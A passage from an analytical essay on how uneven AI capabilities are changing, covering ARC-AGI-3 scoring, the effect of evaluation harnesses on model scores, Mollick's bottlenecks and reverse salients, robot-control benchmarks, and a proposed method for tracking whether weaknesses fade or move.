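The scoring rule explains part of the steepness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, treats intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a player needs in a new game. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels count for more and that the penalty for using more actions than a person is quadratic, so a model that takes twice as many actions on a level gets about a quarter of the credit. A model can therefore win levels and still score badly, and its score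 will jump when it learns to win them in fewer actions.

Even so, going from almost nothing to a human level of efficiency within six months is a large change in an ability that many people thought AI lacked. Progress on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was also fast. Faisal reports that the top score in the annual competition, whose winning programs can run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

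*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that each version of these tests is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so each one targets abilities where models are weak at launch rather than a random sample of abilities. A low score at launch therefore doesn't show that models have become more jagged, and a quick rise doesn't show that their whole profile is evening out. According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize itself cautions that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is an AGI.

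If the series' makers ever search hard for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI and find none, that would be a strong sign that AI's weak spots had disappeared. So far, they have found new tasks of this kind each time.

### Measuring a model apart from its harness

The same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got two scores almost 30 points apart. An earlier case shows a possible cause. In July, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple games when it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the fix.

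凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) reports that the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI made two changes to the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the earliest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the old messages instead of deleting them. With these changes, the model also wrote only about a sixth as much text.

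The Next Web covered GPT-6 Astra's similar gap in September under the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). The table doesn't support this conclusion, because Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, well above the 38.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached with its better harness. The software also supplied no knowledge of the games and only kept what the model had already worked out.

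Astra's 99.9 points can't be divided neatly between the model and the harness, because each improvement added more when combined with the other. Retaining reasoning added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 37 to Astra's. Replacing Sol with Astra added 49 points on the standard harness and 62 on the one that retained reasoning. These differences are approximate because OpenAI may have used different games in July.

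The harness can also hide or reveal other differences. On the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% as ARC Prize raised reasoning effort from medium to maximum. On the harness that retained reasoning, all the scores over the same range were between 98.4% and 99.9%, so a tester using only that harness would conclude that extra reasoning hardly matters.

Every test of a model needs some harness, because software has to show the model the game and carry out its moves. Human players remember their plans from one move to the next, so comparing them with a model is less fair when the harness erases the model's plans. But a buyer whose own software doesn't retain reasoning will get something closer to the lower score. Both results are correct, and together they show that GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining weakness is that it performs much worse when it has to rely on the notes it saved.

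Comparisons of jaggedness over time can mislead if the harness changes partway through. The rise from 13.3% in July to 99.9% in September reflects both a better model and better software, so it shouldn't be read as the model's progress alone. Morris and colleagues distinguish the jaggedness of a model from that of a whole system with its tools, and a useful record would track the two separately.

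### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

Mollick's posts describe the same change from a user's point of view. In the April 2025 passage on "Jagged AGI" that Willison (2025) quotes, Mollick described the weaknesses only as hard to find without expertise.

According to *The Shape of AI* (December 2025), models could not learn new tasks permanently, read medical images well enough to replace doctors, or push back enough to replace therapists. They invented facts less often than before, but still too often for work that requires complete accuracy. It calls such problems bottlenecks because a single one can stop a system from doing a whole job.

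His best example is a study in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. It did about twelve years' worth of work in two days, and was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These problems caused less than 1% of the errors, yet they still left work for a person. Other bottlenecks have nothing to do with ability, such as the time patients must spend in a clinical trial, which finding possible drugs faster doesn't shorten.

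Mollick uses the term "reverse salient" for a single weakness that holds back a whole technology. The term comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the development of electrical systems. Fixing such a weakness can make many abilities more useful at once. For example, models had long been able to summarise a book for a slide presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro could draw each slide as a picture, which made the skill at summarising much more useful.

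On this account, the frontier advances in sudden jumps, and developers concentrate on the weaknesses that block valuable work. Weaknesses that companies notice and can profit from fixing are therefore more likely to fade than those that cost nobody much money.

In November 2026, Mollick found that Claude Fable 5.2's gaps were mainly in taste and judgment, including not knowing when to stop. The three accounts suggest that weaknesses move to harder work as models improve, but Mollick's tests also became harder. A model from April 2025 would have failed at a large project long before it could ruin it with too many rules. Mollick also didn't repeat December's list in November, so the accounts don't show how many of the old weaknesses had gone.

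Mowshowitz similarly found that Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most ordinary uses. The difference appeared in long or difficult tasks. Models may already handle ordinary uses nearly as well as possible, or the new model may have improved mostly where its predecessors were already strong.

### Robot control

AI systems have quickly improved at physical work, one of Toner's sources of jaggedness, since her talk. In Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid tests, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano, did every sum on an abacus, and fitted every part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor.

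Those three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack between them. The average has risen, but the lowest score on this list is still zero. To most people, loading laundry is easier than playing chess with a robot's hand, so the results are also jagged in the usual sense.

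Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks of robot control. On five that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress for that first year and then improved sharply in the same three months, which is the kind of lurch that Mollick describes.

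Playground also looked for the cause. Language models control robots by writing code, so models that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which made its odds of outscoring a given rival about nine times as high as predicted. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was much better than its predecessor at coding but only slightly better at robot control. Playground believes that some companies have trained their models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If so, the models' weakness at robot control is shrinking because developers targeted it, and it would have shrunk more slowly through general improvement alone.

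On real robots, the best language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in one benchmark. Each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that the best model would complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year at the pace of improvement since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. The faster forecast relies on only three months of data.

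A model's ability to control a robot also depends on the harness. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.7, working with a robot dog, was at least ten times faster than human teams on every task that any of those teams had completed. A claim that AI can or can't control a robot is therefore incomplete without a description of how the model is connected to the robot.

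### Three ways a profile could change

"Jaggedness is fading" can mean that the weakest abilities are improving, that the spread between abilities is shrinking, or that old weaknesses have disappeared while others remain on harder tasks. The table gives invented scores in standard deviations above or below the human average. "New task" is a task that nobody thought to test at first. *J* is the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues, calculated here without clipping.

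| | Mathematics | Office work | Pictures | New task | *J*, first three | *J*, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Floor rises | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Spread shrinks | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weaknesses move | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

When only the floor rises, the system reaches the human average at everything and stays as uneven as before, as Pueyo expects. The index doesn't reflect this improvement. The last two rows are identical on the original three tasks, so retesting on those tasks alone could not distinguish them.

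AI systems can overcome particular weaknesses quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from nearly zero to a human level, and parts of robot control are improving fast. The fall in Gemini's jaggedness index is consistent with a narrowing gap between strengths and weaknesses, but it rests on two tests. Coey thinks the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing overall, but gives no measurements. Mollick's accounts and the failure of all six models in Hong's tests of real work are what one would expect if weaknesses were moving to harder tasks. This evidence is not enough to choose between the last two rows.

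Telling them apart would require two sets of private tasks, one fixed and one changing. Testers would run every new model on the fixed set twice, once with the same harness each time and once with the best harness available, to separate progress in models from progress in software. The tests would also need maximum scores well above what current models reach.

Each year, the testers would also add new tasks, which they should draw at random from a broad catalogue, such as a list of occupational skills, instead of picking tasks that current models fail. Searching for failures separately, and recording how much effort it took, would still be worthwhile because gaps like the one in Bhatia's puzzle solver are too rare to find by random sampling.

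Testing whether the unevenness is fading would require people to attempt the new tasks too. If AI's remaining failures are on work that most people also do badly, such as designing a delightful course on difficult poetry, its profile is becoming more like a human one. If it fails at new tasks that people find easy, its profile is still jagged.

Finally, the testers should give the new tasks to older models. If a model from 2027 does badly on a task and its predecessors did just as badly, the weakness already existed but nobody had tested for it. If the predecessors did better, training has created a new weakness while fixing old ones.
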